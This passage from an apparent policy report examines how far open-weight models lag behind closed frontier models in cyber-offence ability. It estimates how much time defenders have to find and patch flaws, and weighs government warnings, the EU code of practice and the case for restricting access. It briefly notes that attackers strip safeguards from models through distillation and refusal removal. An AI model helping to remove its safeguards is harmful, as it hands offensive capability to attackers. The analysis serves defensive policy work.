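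The test is also least precise for the abilities that matter most, because only 8 of its 70 tasks are at expert level. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the lag may look slightly longer than it is. However, the closest matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

Open models may also take longer to catch up after a sudden jump in closed models' capabilities. AISI measured the lag using closed models released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says the result does not predict how soon open models will match those two. If the measured lag held, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, but AISI does not appear to have published a test showing that one did.

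The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight equivalents of the Astra models during 2027. AISI's estimate of the lag would put an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, and one of GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. The two estimates agree, but Haigh's is much less precise. A model released in December 2027 would fit his forecast despite coming almost 16 months after GPT-6 Astra.

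### What the delay is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Much of that time goes on repairs. For a flaw to be safely out of the way when an open model arrives,

time left for finding flaws = lag − time to write the patch − time to install it

Open-source maintainers who worked with Anthropic took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. If half of the still-unpatched machines get the patch every 32 days, the median in Verizon's study, it takes another 106 days to reach 90% of all machines. The table shows how long defenders then have to find flaws, assuming each fix takes the same two weeks.

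| Half of machines patched within | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 1 day | 93 days | 184 days |
| 14 days | 61 days | 153 days | 244 days |
| 3 days | 98 days | 189 days | 280 days |

With a four-month lag and typical patching, defenders would have to find every flaw on the first day. Cutting the median patching time from 32 days to 3 would give them 96 more days to find flaws, slightly more than the 91 they would gain if the lag grew from four months to seven.

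The period that restrictions are supposed to provide also starts when the closed model comes out, before defenders can use it fully. GPT-6 Cyber reached its first Red customers 63 days after Astra's release. Subtracting those days from the four-month column leaves nothing in the first two rows and 35 days in the third. This overstates the loss, since some testers had Astra earlier and others had GPT-5.6-Cyber, but slow vetting does use up that period.

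Restrictions keep some of their value after an open model catches up, because the best closed models will have improved in the meantime. If open models trail by a constant lag L, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months gives a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. That lead matters for hardened targets, but restricting the newest models does not protect Marlow Freight, which the older models could already break into.

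### What governments say

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would pose a greater risk than expected and that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Meserole had told Congress that the newest models followed a trend visible for nearly two years and should have surprised nobody. Both accounts may be right, since he also said that policymakers knew little about the trend.

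The NCSC went further in December, after AISI's results on Zero Energy, in Haigh's statement *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The title is stronger than some of his claims. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he cautions against applying the results to every hardened organisation and says they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

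Haigh advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, watching for intruders, keeping tested backups and disconnecting old machines that nobody can patch. He acknowledges that none of this is new but says the urgency is new. His hardest recommendation to follow is dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A company with a part-time IT contractor can probably do that only where updates install automatically.

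The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess and reduce. The other three are chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The definition of cyber offence covers models that make attacks much easier for newcomers or let attackers do much more damage. Automated discovery of flaws is only an example, so a model doesn't have to act alone to fall within the definition.

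In this respect the code is closer to DeepMind's threshold than to OpenAI's Critical level. But signatories set their own risk tiers, so the code doesn't define how much help to attackers is unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are mandatory. Those duties also apply to developers of the most capable open-weight models, though no one can recall copies that criminals have already downloaded.

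### The case for restricting access, and against

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so every restriction also hinders them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models to investigate. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue solves this problem. The Vanguard USA reports that other researchers say Blue's limits still leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

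A common argument against restrictions is that the abilities will spread anyway. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5. On structured hacking tasks, the model was competitive with closed models released only one to two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that models like Mythos Preview will spread, and that nobody can contain the danger by containing one model.

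Restrictions can still be useful even if, as these arguments show, they are temporary. A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it to repair the most important software. Restrictions may also lengthen the delay. Meserole describes how rivals use distillation, training their own models on a stronger model's answers, to copy its abilities but not its safeguards. If the stronger model refuses to write exploits, rivals have fewer exploits to copy. When attackers use a closed model, its developer can also catch them, as Anthropic caught GTG-1002.

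Preventing a model from writing exploits should hinder attackers more than defenders. But defenders also need exploits to check suspected flaws, such as the thousands that Anthropic's models have found and nobody has reviewed. This is a good reason to give vetted researchers a model that can write exploits as well as find flaws, as Daybreak Red does.

Defenders need money as well as access. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its search of the Linux kernel, which covered 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 each. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative for people who defend critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

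The case for restricting access is strongest for work that only the best closed models can do, such as breaking hardened browsers and operating systems. The case is weak for exploiting old flaws on neglected systems, because ARTEX and a cheap open-weight model can already do that. In either case, vetting has to be quick or happen in advance, because a company that finds an intruder on its network can't wait a week for approval.
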